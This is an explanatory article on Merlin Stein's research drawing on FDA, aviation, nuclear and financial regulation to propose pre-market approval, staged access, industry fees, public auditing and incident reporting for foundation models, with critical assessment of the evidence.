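# Merlin Stein's use of high-risk industry precedents to design AI regulation

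## Merlin Stein's studies and how the FDA approves a medical device

Merlin Stein researches the governance of artificial intelligence (AI) and has examined, with several co-authors, what AI regulators could borrow from industries that already manage severe risks. Regulators in medicine, aviation, nuclear power and finance demand evidence of safety, inspect companies or collect reports of accidents. Stein and the co-authors use these regimes as sector precedents, which are existing arrangements in other industries that serve as evidence for how to regulate AI. Much of the work concerns foundation models, which are AI models, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, that can do many different tasks and that other companies build products on. Of these precedents, Stein has examined the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in the most detail. The FDA is the federal agency that decides whether a new drug or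 a high-risk medical device may go on sale.

### Stein and the main works

At the end of 2023 Stein was a doctoral candidate at the University of Oxford, and the 2024 papers list an email address at its Blavatnik School of Government. Stein's doctoral work dealt at least partly with post-deployment monitoring, which means collecting information on how people use a released AI system and what effects it has. By March 2026 Stein listed affiliations with Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI.

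The argument from other industries begins with *Safe before sale* (2023), published by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation. Stein wrote it with Connor Dunlop, then the institute's EU policy lead. They asked under what conditions approval before sale reduces the risks of drugs and medical software, and how regulators might apply it to foundation models. They recommended a similar approval requirement for AI, with access for outside evaluators and fees from industry. They drew on published literature and 20 interviews: nine with civil society organisations, six with experts on medical software regulation (including former FDA leaders), three with leading AI laboratories and two with outside evaluators and auditors of AI. Stein and Dunlop concede that the sample is small and that many interviewees may strongly support an FDA model. The interviews are therefore better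 evidence of how the FDA works than of whether AI needs something like it.

Two of the later works cover AI systems after release. In *Safe beyond sale*, a June 2024 blog post, Stein and Dunlop (2024) asked what governments need to know about AI systems already in use and which companies hold that information. They based their argument on reporting practices in other sectors, such as the FDA's population-wide monitoring of drugs and accident investigation in transport. In October, Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024) published *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*. They listed specific figures that governments could request from AI companies, alongside comparable practices from other sectors. For example, they compared tracking how many minutes per month a model is unavailable to the UK financial regulator's monitoring of payment providers such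 as Visa.

The remaining 2024 study, *Public vs Private Bodies* by Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, draws on the widest range of cases. It compares nine auditing regimes, most of them American, to work out who should audit which parts of advanced AI and how much staff a public auditor would need. The regimes cover subjects ranging from the airworthiness of civil aircraft to the annual reports of public companies. Stein and his colleagues found that public bodies do more of the auditing where the dangers are greater and harder to check. They describe how each regime divides the work but don't measure how well it succeeds.

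Stein's later publications still deal with what happens after AI systems are released, but they draw less on other industries and mostly don't make comparisons with other regulators. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* (Cihon, Stein and colleagues, 2025) scores software on a scale inspired by the levels of autonomy used for self-driving cars, medical robots and aviation, but it does not draw on how those industries are regulated. Stein was also one of 17 co-authors of *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025), which calls for better measurement of how far people over-rely on language models. The most recent paper, *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), counts 177,436 public tools for AI agents, which are systems that can act on other software, for example by sending an email or making a payment. The share of downloads going to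 tools that let an agent act, and not just read or analyse, rose from 27 to 65 per cent in 16 months. Stein bases the case for monitoring on these counts and on a trial with British financial authorities.

### Why the FDA was the favoured comparison

Calls for an "FDA for AI" were common in 2023 but usually lacked detail. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, told a US Senate hearing that May that the first priority was to require an FDA-style safety review of AI systems before wide use. Two leading AI researchers, Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio, also called for FDA-style oversight. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the US Commerce Department, asked for evidence on how to hold AI developers accountable, and the Ada Lovelace Institute counted 43 submissions that mentioned the FDA as an inspiration.

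Stein and Dunlop set out to supply the missing detail, not to show that the FDA's approach is the best one for AI. They took the approach seriously because drug development and AI both move fast, involve many complex components and carry uncertain risks to human safety that may differ between groups of people. Large private companies that sell across borders dominate both markets. The FDA also has more than a century of experience with products of this kind, and by 2022 it employed about 18,000 people.

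The FDA's power to keep a product off the market grew out of a disaster. The Pure Food and Drugs Act of 1906 banned interstate trade in adulterated and misbranded food and drugs, but it did not require manufacturers to show that new drugs were safe. Several bills to widen the agency's powers failed in Congress between 1930 and 1937. Then, in 1937, a medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide, which contained an untested and toxic solvent, killed more than 100 people. The following year Congress passed the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which required manufacturers to submit new drugs for review before selling them.

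In 1962, the Kefauver-Harris Amendment added a legal requirement to prove that a drug works, not only that it is safe. The FDA had already refused to approve thalidomide, a drug for pregnant women that caused deformities in some 20,000 children worldwide. Congress did not require the riskiest medical devices to be approved before sale until 1976, a step missing from the timeline in *Safe before sale*.

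Stein and Dunlop conclude that AI regulators should act before a comparable harm occurs. Their history also shows how hard that is, because Congress was already considering the legislation that became the 1938 Act but passed it only after people died.

### Device classes, approval gates and endpoints

The FDA sorts medical devices into three classes by risk. Class I devices are low-risk and Class II devices medium-risk. Class III devices could cause severe harm, typically because they are invasive, support life or guide a critical clinical decision. The agency asks for more evidence for higher classes and more novel products. Only about 2 per cent of stand-alone medical software falls into Class III, so few software products go through the full procedure. Software that is low-risk or resembles an existing product goes through a much shorter one.

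An approval gate is a point in development that a product may pass only after the regulator accepts the evidence of its safety and efficacy. A product is considered safe if its risks are judged acceptable, so it need not be free of risk. Efficacy is the probability that the product benefits a defined group of patients with a particular medical problem.

Much of that evidence comes from clinical trials. Each trial has endpoints, which are target outcomes that researchers analyse statistically to judge safety or efficacy. For a heart stent, an endpoint might be the percentage reduction in major cardiac events. The developer and the FDA agree on the endpoints before the trial starts, which makes it hard for a developer with disappointing results to switch to a more favourable measure.

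### The five steps for a Class III device

Stein and Dunlop explain the procedure using the example of hypothetical software that looks for a suitable vein and guides a robotic arm to draw blood. They combine and simplify features of the drug and device procedures, so their account only outlines the FDA's method.

The first step is discovery and development. The developer decides what the product is for and works out its risk class with the FDA's help, because the class determines all the later tests. The blood-drawing software goes into Class III, as an in vitro diagnostic device. While training the AI model, the developer runs internal tests and records the data and algorithms in a quality management system, a standardised set of processes and records that the FDA can inspect later. The developer must also tell the FDA why the new software is necessary, for example because it saves time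 or improves quality.

The next step is pre-clinical research, which for a drug means tests on animals. The developer proposes endpoints, and the FDA approves them and then reviews the results before anyone tests the product on people. Software like the blood-drawing system would not usually need this step, because it automates a procedure clinics already perform.

Clinical research, the third step, tests the product on human volunteers. Drug trials have three phases. The first involves fewer than 100 participants and takes several months to find a safe dose. The second involves up to several hundred patients and lasts up to two years, and the third involves up to 3,000 volunteers and lasts one to four years. For any product, an institutional review board (an ethics committee) examines the research plan, and the FDA must approve the design before the trial begins. An independent contractor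 then runs the study.

In the example, the developers ask the FDA for a simpler design, with observational studies instead of randomised controlled trials, and the agency agrees. The trial takes place at 15 facilities with 50 patients each and aims to show 98 per cent accuracy and shorter waiting times. Nobody reports a significant adverse event.

The trial has 750 patients in all, so if each has one blood draw, a 98 per cent target allows 15 failures. Zero serious events among 750 people is weaker evidence of safety than it looks, because it is still compatible, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, with a true rate of about one in 250. At that rate, a widely used product would injure many patients.

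After the trial, the developer sends the FDA the results, a review of benefits and risks, and a statement of the intended uses and limitations. The submission also includes a predetermined change control plan, which sets out how the developer may change the software once it is approved without applying again, unless the change adds a new use.

In the fourth step, specialist FDA staff review the submission and may inspect the developer's records or visit its sites. For a product as novel as the blood-drawing software, they might ask for more information and consult an advisory committee, whose members can include scientists, patients, and representatives of consumer organisations and industry. If the agency delegates the decision to the committee, only the scientifically qualified members vote. The review ends in either approval and registration, or a refusal with a request for more evidence.

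The fifth step, after approval, is post-market monitoring. Every device carries a unique identifier so investigators can trace a fault to its cause, and the FDA keeps a database of adverse events and recalls. In the example, someone reports a safety incident with the software, and the agency inspects the company's facilities and internal emails. Every six months it also reviews a 1 per cent sample of patient data and interviews patients and staff at a randomly selected facility. If it finds a safety problem, it can issue a recall. Monitoring matters more for software than for drugs, because the FDA lets software onto the market with more uncertainty about its risks and then monitors it continuously.

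### The burden of proof and the placing of gates

At each gate, the developer bears the burden of proof and cannot sell the product without showing that it is safe and effective. Without a gate, the regulator would have to show that a product already on sale is dangerous, usually while knowing less about it than the company does. A former chief counsel of the FDA told Stein and Dunlop that the burden falls on industry, "so there is interest in educating the FDA about the technology". If companies don't volunteer trial results and patient data, the agency can legally demand them. The public sees much less, since the FDA releases only a summary of safety and efficacy after approval.

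The burden extends to parts that the developer did not make. Every component of a device must undergo testing, although the FDA reviews a component faster if it has reviewed it before. If a device contains open-source software of unknown origin, the developer must either isolate that software from the critical components or show that it is safe.

An effective gate falls between risk origination, the point where a risk first arises, and risk proliferation, the point after which it spreads beyond control. It must come late enough for the regulator to identify the risk and early enough to stop it. The gap can be narrow. Some risks, such as a device working worse for certain groups of patients, may stay hidden until the developer says whether the device is meant for a hospital or a care home. For a technology with many possible uses, such as gene editing, the FDA makes developers specify the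 intended use and permits human trials in only a few cases, where other treatments are riskier or much less likely to work. Stein and Dunlop argue that approval before sale can work even for fairly versatile medical products, because regulators understand the routes to harm and all of those routes start with distribution to consumers, where the FDA can step in.

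## What the FDA study proposes for AI: approval before sale, staged access and industry fees

### Why Stein and Dunlop chose the FDA

In *Safe before sale*, Stein and Dunlop propose giving regulators power over foundation models similar to the FDA's power over high-risk medical products. Their 20 interviews give this proposal only limited support, since many interviewees may already favour the FDA model. Ten did not agree to be named, so readers cannot judge how far the group favoured it.

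Stein and Dunlop say in a footnote that the safety regimes in aviation and cybersecurity could also inspire AI regulation, but that the FDA's approach is among the few that score well on most of the dimensions they examined. They took the dimensions from research on regulation and auditing, and arranged each one so that the top end suits complex, new technologies with severe and uncertain risks. The FDA's oversight of Class III products scored higher than the oversight of GPT-4 on every dimension. The comparison shows how much stricter the FDA is, but not whether this kind of strictness reduces harm or whether aviation's methods would suit AI less well.

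### From the likeness to an approval gate

Stein and Dunlop argue, from their interviews and recent literature, that foundation models are at least as complex as Class III medical devices, more novel and potentially just as dangerous. Foundation models also reach millions of people across the whole economy, so their failures could do wider damage than those of any medical device. Stein and Dunlop therefore conclude that governments should regulate the two similarly.

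They then consider where an approval gate could go. The FDA's gates work because the agency can usually recognise a risk before it spreads. But the risks of foundation models arise and spread at many points along the supply chain, which runs from the suppliers of data and computing power, through the model's developer, to the companies that build applications on it.

Racial stereotyping in a model's output, for example, could come from the training data, the way the developer cleaned the data, or the prompts users are allowed to enter. Criminals have reportedly used GPT-4 to write code for phishing, which tricks people into giving up personal information. That risk could have arisen in training, when the model learned to write code in general, or after release, when OpenAI let users make such requests. It could have spread through a leaked model, a public chatbot or another company's application.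 Developers may also discover unexpected abilities, sometimes only after release, when withdrawing the model is difficult.

Stein and Dunlop want checks along the whole chain, from development to use. Checks during development can't reveal every risk, because nobody yet knows all the uses. Leaving all checks to the companies that build applications would be too late, because the risk may already have spread. The main approval would come just before the developer makes the model widely available, which they call "the most obvious point at which risks can proliferate", and would cover risks that arise in any setting. Existing regulators in fields such as health or energy would then approve high-risk uses separately, covering the risks that depend on the setting.

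The likeness to medical devices does not by itself justify this conclusion. Complexity, novelty and severity show that mistakes would do serious harm and that a company's own assurances are not enough, but not that an examiner could find the danger before release. Stein and Dunlop themselves find that the two technologies differ on that point. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar?* (2024) notes that if hundreds of applications depend on one model, its failure could cascade through all of them, but also that it is harder to predict where people will use the model and whom it will affect. An early check is therefore more valuable but less informative. The AI Now Institute's *What can we learn from the FDA model for AI regulation?* treats the difficulty of prediction as decisive. It finds that the FDA's approach transfers most directly to finished applications and meets "potentially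 intractable challenges" with foundation models, because no test can identify every possible harm in advance.

Despite this objection, there is a narrower case for requiring approval before sale. An examiner can test whether a model gives useful help with a cyberattack without knowing who will use the model. For dangers of that kind, the approval process can be worthwhile even if it doesn't catch everything.

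The value of approval before release also depends on how the developer releases the model. A company that runs the model on its own servers and sells access can still change or withdraw it, as Stein and Dunlop note when they discuss user complaints. If the developer publishes the model for download, nobody can retrieve the copies. Approval before release is therefore most important for downloadable models, although a company that keeps control can still act too late. Stein and Dunlop do not propose a different approval point for the two cases, and they list whether a foundation model can feasibly be recalled as an open question.

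They also leave open whether every foundation model should go through the same procedure. They suggest that regulators could sort models into tiers by generality, distribution method, and number of users and applications. Because nobody can count users before release, the number of users could move a model into a stricter tier later but could not determine whether it needs approval in the first place.

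### What a developer would submit

To seek approval, the developer would submit the results of tests and audits, both its own and those of outside auditors. It would also submit the results of red teaming, in which testers act as attackers and try to make the model fail. It might add results from a sandbox, a small-scale deployment in real conditions under the regulator's supervision. The submission would include documents from earlier in the process, such as a description of the training data and a model card, which explains how the model works, how the developer tested it and what it is for. Stein and Dunlop want the card to include a risk assessment and an evaluation of the model's capabilities.

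Most of these requirements have a counterpart in the FDA's procedures, as the table shows.

| FDA practice | Proposed counterpart for AI |
|---|---|
| Early discussions before a formal application | Notice to the regulator before a large training run |
| Unique identifier on each device | Registry of the advanced chips used in training |
| Quality management system | Compulsory records on the model and its training data |
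| Clinical trial | Sandbox or staged access |
| Predetermined change control plan | List of planned modifications, with new checks for anything outside it |
| Extra approval for off-the-shelf software in critical settings | Sector regulator's approval for high-risk uses |

A chip registry is one of the looser parallels. It would record only who holds the hardware, whereas a device identifier leads investigators to a faulty product. The registry could reveal a large training run that a developer had failed to report, but not what the finished model can do.

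The rule on off-the-shelf software is easier to apply to AI. If an electricity company wanted to use a foundation model in a critical system, the model would already have general approval, so the energy regulator would examine only the new use. In a hospital, the evidence for a new use could resemble a clinical study. For example, software that allocates doctors' time according to the symptoms patients describe might need an observational study.

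The regulator would make the final decision, but in uncertain cases it would consult a committee of independent experts, consumers, industry representatives and people whom the model might affect, much as the FDA consults patients. Stein and Dunlop see this partly as a way to give the public a say, and mention panels and citizens' juries as possible forms.

Stein and Dunlop would start with lighter approval requirements and stronger transparency, because too few standards exist to set strict thresholds. At an Ada Lovelace Institute meeting in May 2023, experts from industry, civil society and government largely agreed that there was no established "state of the art" for developing foundation models safely. Developers would at first disclose a great deal and provide exploratory evidence, and the regulator would learn from each application. Once regulators had agreed on international benchmarks,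 they would set standard thresholds and endpoints like those in the FDA's trials. They could tighten the rules through binding guidance, which is quicker than passing a new law.

This follows the FDA's practice with new medicines. The agency starts with a broad demand, for instance that the drug not harm the body, and reviews the developer's early evidence. It then makes more specific demands, such as about how long the body takes to eliminate the drug.

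Approval would be difficult early on because developers would have to prove their models safe before anyone had defined what counts as proof. If the evidence were ambiguous, the regulator would have to either let the model through, which would leave the burden of proof with little effect, or block it on its own judgement, which would mean the approval was not light. Stein and Dunlop don't say which they would prefer. The regulator would also learn little from its early decisions unless it later found out which were mistakes, so the approval process depends on good monitoring after release.

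Reports have since emerged that the Trump administration planned to vet the most advanced AI models before their public release. Rozenshtein, Frazier and Ball (2026) discussed these reports in May 2026 in *Scaling Laws, Rapid Response*, under the heading of an "FDA for AI".

### Staged access as a small trial

Staged access applies the approach of a small clinical trial to AI. The developer first releases a model to a small group, such as vetted researchers, under controlled conditions, and widens access only as evidence of safety accumulates. Stein and Dunlop compare this with the few narrow trials the FDA allows for gene editing. They want to avoid testing a new model on the whole population at once.

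The FDA study also proposes staged access as a stopgap. Sandboxes and outside audits need methods, standards and qualified people, which take time to develop. Until these are in place, a regulator could allow a model's release only under strict and controllable conditions. Staged access is useful while the approval process is weakest because it limits the damage from a mistaken approval, even if no one knows in advance what the mistake is.

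Giving vetted researchers access to a model is a weaker test than a clinical trial. A trial recruits patients who resemble those who will take the drug and measures an outcome that the developer and the FDA have agreed on. Vetted researchers may be good at finding dangerous abilities, but they do not resemble the public, so their experience is weak evidence of how often ordinary users will come to harm. Sandboxes with representative users, which Stein and Dunlop also suggest, would be closer to a trial.

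Rare harms may not appear even in a representative group. If 10,000 people try a model and none suffers serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 3,300 at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. Among 100 million users, that would be about 30,000 people. A small group also cannot reveal effects that appear only when most people use a model, such as widespread disinformation.

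Stein and Dunlop also use the related term "structured access" for letting outside evaluators and civil society groups examine models. The developer would give different people different levels of access, to protect trade secrets and reduce the risk of a leak.

### Paying for the regulator

Stein and Dunlop want an AI regulator to have at least as much money as the regulators of other dangerous technologies. They point to the UK's Civil Aviation Authority, which has revenue of £140 million and more than 1,000 staff, and its Office for Nuclear Regulation, which has about £90 million and 700 staff. They argue that an EU-wide agency would need far more, since the EU is more than six times the size of the UK.

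Part of the money would come from compulsory fees on AI developers above a certain size, which the regulator might define by annual turnover. Stein and Dunlop point out that companies paid about half of the FDA's roughly $8 billion budget in 2023, and that fees provide 80 per cent of the European Medicines Agency's budget.

The official figures differ somewhat from Stein and Dunlop's. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Budget* (2026), the FDA's final budget for 2023 was $6.72 billion, of which fees made up $3.13 billion, or 47 per cent. Fees provided about 67 per cent of funding in the human drugs programme but only 40 per cent in the devices programme, which is the closer model for AI. For the European Medicines Agency, EUbusiness quoted a Spanish minister as putting the share at around 89 per cent in 2023, and the agency's *Funding*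 page gives 91.5 per cent for 2026. Medicines regulators thus normally rely heavily on fees, and if anything Stein and Dunlop understated this in the European case.

They recommend that industry pay for the regulator, which seems to conflict with their claim that oversight independent of industry's expertise and funding has been "proven to discover more, and more significant, risks and inaccuracies".

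The evidence for the claim is weaker than "proven" suggests. Stein and Dunlop cite two works, neither of which deals with a public regulator funded by compulsory fees. One concerns auditors who may go on to sell other services to the companies they audit. The other, *Is mandated independence necessary for audit quality?* (Jamal and Sunder, 2011), reports a field experiment in the unregulated market for certifying baseball cards and compares independence with other qualities of an auditor, such as competence and price. *Regulation, Competition and Independence in a Certification Society*, a related paper on the same market, found little evidence of a race to the bottom, although the leading certifiers also sold other services.

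Compulsory fees remove most of the influence that a single company would have over the FDA as an ordinary client. Companies that hire their own auditors can choose lenient ones and dismiss strict ones, and the auditors know this. But a company that owes a fee to the FDA cannot take its application to a rival agency or refuse to pay after an unfavourable decision.

Manufacturers can collectively press the FDA for faster reviews when they negotiate its user fees, even if no single company can buy a particular decision. The fee agreement includes targets for how quickly the agency reviews products, and Congress renews the arrangement every five years. An AI regulator might be more exposed to this pressure than the FDA, because only a few companies develop the most capable models and each would pay a large part of the regulator's income.

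Stein and Dunlop also expect fees to protect the regulator from political decisions. The FDA has only partial protection, because Congress sets both its public funding and the amount it may collect in fees each year. Between 2021 and 2026, fee income rose by about 32 per cent and public funding by only 4 per cent, according to the Congressional Research Service. An AI regulator would be more independent if the law fixed the fee by a formula, such as a share of turnover, and kept companies out of any negotiation over its performance targets, though Stein and Dunlop don't go into this much detail.

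The same question came up after Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called in July 2026 for a US-led standards body for frontier AI. A discussion published by Lawfare compared the proposed body to FINRA, the organisation through which American brokers regulate themselves. It also raised the concern that other countries might not accept an industry-funded American body as an international authority.

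### Three limits of the FDA model

Stein and Dunlop concede that the FDA does little about systemic risks, which are harms to society and not just to the individual user. The agency concentrates on danger to life and on whether a product safely does what its maker claims, which can leave discrimination undetected. One medical program, for example, systematically misjudged the needs of Black patients because it relied on past spending on their care. As remedies, Stein and Dunlop take up the legal scholar Nathalie Smuha's proposals for compulsory impact assessments with public feedback, public monitoring of AI's effects on society, and rights to information and participation that do not depend on proof of individual harm. None of these comes from the FDA, so its precedent is least helpful for systemic risk, one of their main reasons for thinking foundation models more dangerous than medical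 devices.

Another weakness is that a multi-stage clinical trial can cost tens of millions of dollars, which favours large companies and can leave a market with few competitors. Fees add to the cost. According to BioSpace's *FDA Commissioner Marty Makary Proposes Lowering Industry User Fees*, Makary thought lower fees would make it easier for small companies and academics to take part.

Stein and Dunlop suggest helping small AI companies as the European Medicines Agency helps small pharmaceutical companies, with advice from a dedicated office and reduced fees. They write that this support contributed to a rise in the approval rate for small and medium-sized applicants from 40 per cent in 2016 to 89 per cent in 2020. The figures are correct, but the European Medicines Agency's *Success rate for marketing authorisation applications from SMEs doubles* (2021) describes the support and the rise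 without showing that one caused the other. The office had already existed for 11 years in 2016, when the rate was 40 per cent.

Including more years makes the rise look more like chance. The Science|Business article *Incentives help biotech SMEs to greater success in drug approvals* gives a rate of 49 per cent for 2007 to 2010 and 62 per cent for 2011 to 2014, so 2016 was an unusually low starting point. By 2022 the rate had fallen back to 42 per cent, according to the European Medicines Agency's *Small and medium-sized enterprise (SME) Office annual report 2022*. It was 87.5 per cent in 2024, when the agency's *SME annual report 2024* counted seven positive opinions, which implies only eight decisions. One different outcome would have changed that rate by more than 12 percentage points. The support may well help small companies, but these figures are not good evidence that it does.

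Stein and Dunlop also propose faster procedures for clearly promising AI, for instance in scientific research. Shortcuts have caused problems at the FDA, which clears many devices because they resemble a product already on the market. Over several generations, the devices can come to differ greatly from the one the agency originally examined. Developers of foundation models release new versions often, so a similar shortcut for AI could cause the same problem.

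The FDA sometimes depends on industry for expertise. Stein and Dunlop report that about a quarter of its advisory committee members had conflicts of interest over a five-year period, though the article they cite dates from 2008. The agency regularly waives its rule against such members taking part because it needs their knowledge. The consulting firm McKinsey advised the FDA on opioid policy while drug companies were paying the firm to help sell opioids.

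Stein and Dunlop recommend the European agency's stricter rule as a model. The agency's experts may hold no financial or other interests in the industry, and it publishes their CVs and declarations of interest. Such a rule works only if there are enough qualified people outside the companies, and much of the expertise in AI is inside a few laboratories. To increase the supply, they propose accrediting outside evaluators and giving them access to government computing facilities.

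## What comparisons across industries show about auditors and incident reporting

A government that accredits outside evaluators must still decide which tests to leave to them and which to run itself. *Public vs Private Bodies*, a 2024 paper by Stein and colleagues, addresses this question by comparing nine auditing regimes. In the paper, "audit" means any outside examination of a developer or its models, including evaluations, inspections and monitoring, and "advanced AI" means state-of-the-art general-purpose models.

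Stein, Gandhi and colleagues revised their 2024 paper in August 2025 and retitled its online listing *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations*. The five authors and the main conclusions stayed the same. The new abstract mostly replaces "audit" with "evaluation" and places more emphasis on AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models.

### Nine regimes and seven factors

Eight of the nine regimes are American. They cover the airworthiness of civil aircraft, medical software, radio devices, the annual reports of public companies, the rating of financial securities, and cybersecurity at nuclear power plants, defence contractors and power grids. The ninth is the EU's oversight of large online platforms under the Digital Services Act.

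Stein and colleagues divide an audit into developing the method, collecting the evidence and judging it. Aviation regulators take part in all three. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the public body only checks the auditors. To explain such differences, the researchers rated each industry low, medium or high on seven factors, using proxies that others can look up. The table gives their ratings for cybersecurity at nuclear plants.

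| Factor | Proxy | Nuclear cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Potential harm to third parties | Impact and likelihood in the UK's National Risk Register | High: an accident would be "catastrophic" |
| Uncertainty about risk | Length of international standards, and share still in development | Medium: over 2,000 pages, but less than half in development |
| Cost of verification | How invasive the tests are | Medium: inspections and simulations |
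| Sensitivity of information | Government secrecy rules | High: restricted |
| Market concentration | Herfindahl index | High: 1,500 points |
| Specialised skills | Salary for a comparable job | Medium: $122,000 |
| Public attention | Google News results, 2019 to 2024 | High: 43 million |

The top four rows make up what Stein and colleagues call criticality. The Herfindahl index is the sum of the squares of companies' percentage market shares, so a monopoly scores 10,000. The paper counts anything above 1,000 as high.

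High criticality calls for an independent auditor that can keep secrets, because a leaked report could help an attacker. The market is concentrated, so a public body can handle the number of audits even if it cannot hire quickly. Public attention also helps it get staff and money. The actual arrangement fits this reasoning, since public bodies and the plants' own staff collect the evidence, but only public bodies judge it.

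### How much the scores can support

To compare industries, Stein and colleagues counted low as 1, medium as 2 and high as 3, and averaged the ratings.

| Regime | Average score | Regulator's part in the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear cybersecurity | 2.66 | All three steps |
| Aviation | 2.43 | All three steps |
| Medical software | 2.29 | All three steps |
| Large online platforms | 2.00 | All three steps |
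| Defence contractors' cybersecurity | 1.86 | Two steps |
| Power grid cybersecurity | 1.86 | Developing standards |
| Securities ratings | 1.50 | Developing standards |
| Company accounts | 1.43 | Developing standards |
| Radio devices | 1.43 | Developing standards |
| Advanced AI | 1.7 to 2.86 | Not settled |

The averages for nuclear cybersecurity and securities ratings each leave out one factor. With all seven factors included, the averages are 2.57 and 1.57, and the order does not change.

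Stein and colleagues link public involvement mainly to criticality and market concentration. Regulators clearly do more in the industries at the top of the table than in those at the bottom, but the pattern is less clear in the middle. The five ratings average exactly 2.0 for medical software, online platforms, defence contractors and power grids. Yet regulators take part in every step of auditing medical software and online platforms, while for power grids they only help to develop the standards.

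Some of the ratings are also doubtful. For medical software, the paper gives a high rating for harm to third parties, based on an accident involving dangerous goods. The risk register gives that accident a limited impact and a likelihood of 1 to 5 per cent, which is low under the paper's own rule. Correcting this would cut the average for medical software from 2.29 to 2.0. The measure of public attention is even less stable. A search on cybersecurity at nuclear plants returned 860 times as many news results as one on power grids, probably more because of the search terms than because of public concern.

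Stein and colleagues give advanced AI a wide range of scores because they could not settle how much harm it might do or how sensitive the audits would be. The range runs from just above securities ratings to above nuclear cybersecurity. Six of the nine regimes fall within it, including power grids, where private auditors do most of the auditing. The precedents alone therefore do not determine where AI belongs. A government must first judge how dangerous AI is, and Stein and colleagues' main recommendation depends on policymakers sharing their view of the risk.

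### Who should audit what

Stein and colleagues use the comparison to develop a three-step method for choosing an auditor. The first step is to decide whether the audit is critical. If it is, either a public body or a private auditor chosen by a public body should carry it out. Companies should choose their own auditors only where the risks are well understood and the tests are standardised.

The next step is to assess efficiency, which depends on who has, or could build, the necessary staff, skills and access to information. Private auditors can do the work if there are many audits and little of the information is sensitive. The last step is to pick the type of auditor whose strengths match these needs.

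Public bodies can obtain security clearances and legal access, but they hire slowly and may lack rare skills. A private market of auditors grows faster, but Stein and colleagues note that it can reward leniency, citing an experiment on audits of polluting firms in India. Having a public body appoint the auditors reduces the pressure to be lenient but does not remove it, because many appointed auditors also do consulting work.

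For AI, the result depends on how deeply the auditor examines the model. In a black-box test, the auditor sees only the model's inputs and outputs. A white-box test also covers the model's internal workings, and a grey-box test falls in between. Stein and colleagues want public bodies directly involved in grey- and white-box tests of critical risks, such as whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, because the results could show people how to misuse the model. A testing team might combine officials, publicly appointed experts and senior staff from the AI company.

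Stein and his co-authors would leave governance audits, most security audits and black-box benchmarks (standardised sets of test questions) to private auditors. A governance audit checks, for example, how a company manages risk and who is responsible for what. Public bodies would accredit the auditors, set quality standards and penalise poor work.

The recommendation on security audits is the least convincing. Stein and colleagues justify it by calling these audits relatively standardised, but elsewhere they list them among the methods that are still "unstandardized". Their strongest precedent for public auditing is also a security audit, in nuclear cybersecurity. They do make an exception for security audits that involve sensitive information, which could cover much of the work at a leading AI company.

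The division of work may also change over time. In aviation, healthcare and nuclear cybersecurity, public bodies learned from continued access to company information, wrote more standardised guidelines and gradually let private auditors take on more of the work. Stein and colleagues therefore want regulators to have access to both the companies and the private auditors' findings. They cite the Enron scandal, in which financial auditors withheld information, as a reason not to rely on auditors to share it.

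### How many public staff

Stein and colleagues estimate that a public body in a jurisdiction the size of the US would need hundreds of auditing staff if AI remains highly critical and the market remains concentrated. They divided each American regulator's auditing staff count by the revenue of the industry it oversees, then multiplied the result by $25 billion, their 2024 figure for the US generative AI industry.

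Aviation has about 1,800 such staff for $63 billion of revenue, which scales to roughly 720 people for AI. The same scaling gives about 160 people based on medical devices and about 1,670 based on nuclear cybersecurity, but fewer than 30 each based on company accounts, securities ratings and radio devices. The starting numbers are also rough, because where the Federal Aviation Administration did not say how many people worked on audits, Stein and colleagues divided its staff equally among its tasks.

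The staffing estimate rises in direct proportion to the $25 billion revenue figure. If the industry's revenue were $100 billion, the aviation ratio would give about 2,900 staff, even if companies released no more models. Stein and colleagues acknowledge that the size of the industry need not match the demand for audits.

The nuclear figure is especially weak. It is based on cybersecurity spending at nuclear plants rather than the nuclear industry's revenue, so it is not comparable with the aviation figure. Stein and colleagues also put that spending at $0.36 billion. With 36 staff, that would be 100 people per billion dollars, not the 67 they report. The corrected ratio would give 2,500 staff for AI.

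Their survey of 11 people with experience of AI auditing, at AI companies, regulators, universities and non-profit organisations, offers a better check because it ties the number to the work that auditors would do. For a highly critical model, the survey suggests that each of the four most demanding kinds of test would occupy 10 to 100 people for a month. All four would take 40 to 400 person-months, so testing ten models a year would need about 33 to 333 people. That makes "hundreds" plausible but towards the upper end of the range.

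### Whether the regimes work

Stein and colleagues did not measure whether any regime works, so they had to assume that oversight is effective when the type of auditor suits conditions in the industry, an idea from the economist Claude Ménard. They also accept that politics and history shaped each regime. The comparison is therefore good evidence of how governments divide up auditing, but it offers only weak support for recommendations about how they should do it.

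Aviation has one of the highest scores and one of the most involved regulators, yet aviation companies have underreported changes to avoid costs such as retraining, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute's FDA study. The study cites the Boeing 737 MAX, whose faulty flight control system led to two crashes that killed 346 people.

### Reporting incidents after release

Audits will miss some failures, so the Ada Lovelace Institute's study also proposes incident reporting for AI, modelled on MedWatch, the FDA's programme for collecting reports of harm. Developers and the companies that build on their models would have to disclose incidents throughout the supply chain. Professional users such as doctors and teachers might also have to report them.

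The study proposes that incident reporting include near misses, as it does in aviation. A near miss is a failure that could have caused harm but did not. Near misses are usually more common than disasters, so a regulator can learn from them sooner, but they are easier to hide because nobody has been hurt. Whistleblower protection, which the study also calls for, is therefore important to this proposal.

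The study also suggests an AI ombudsman, who would take complaints from people harmed by AI. If a model proved harmful or insecure, the regulator could make companies restrict, suspend or retire it, much as the FDA can recall a product. Reports could also lead to a "concern-based" audit, in which the regulator demands the company's data and documents.

In *Safe beyond sale*, Stein and Dunlop argue that no single company has all the information needed to understand an incident. The company that hosts a model knows which businesses use it, and the company that runs an application knows what people ask it to do. The incident may harm someone who never used the application, such as a job applicant whom an employer rejected based on its output.

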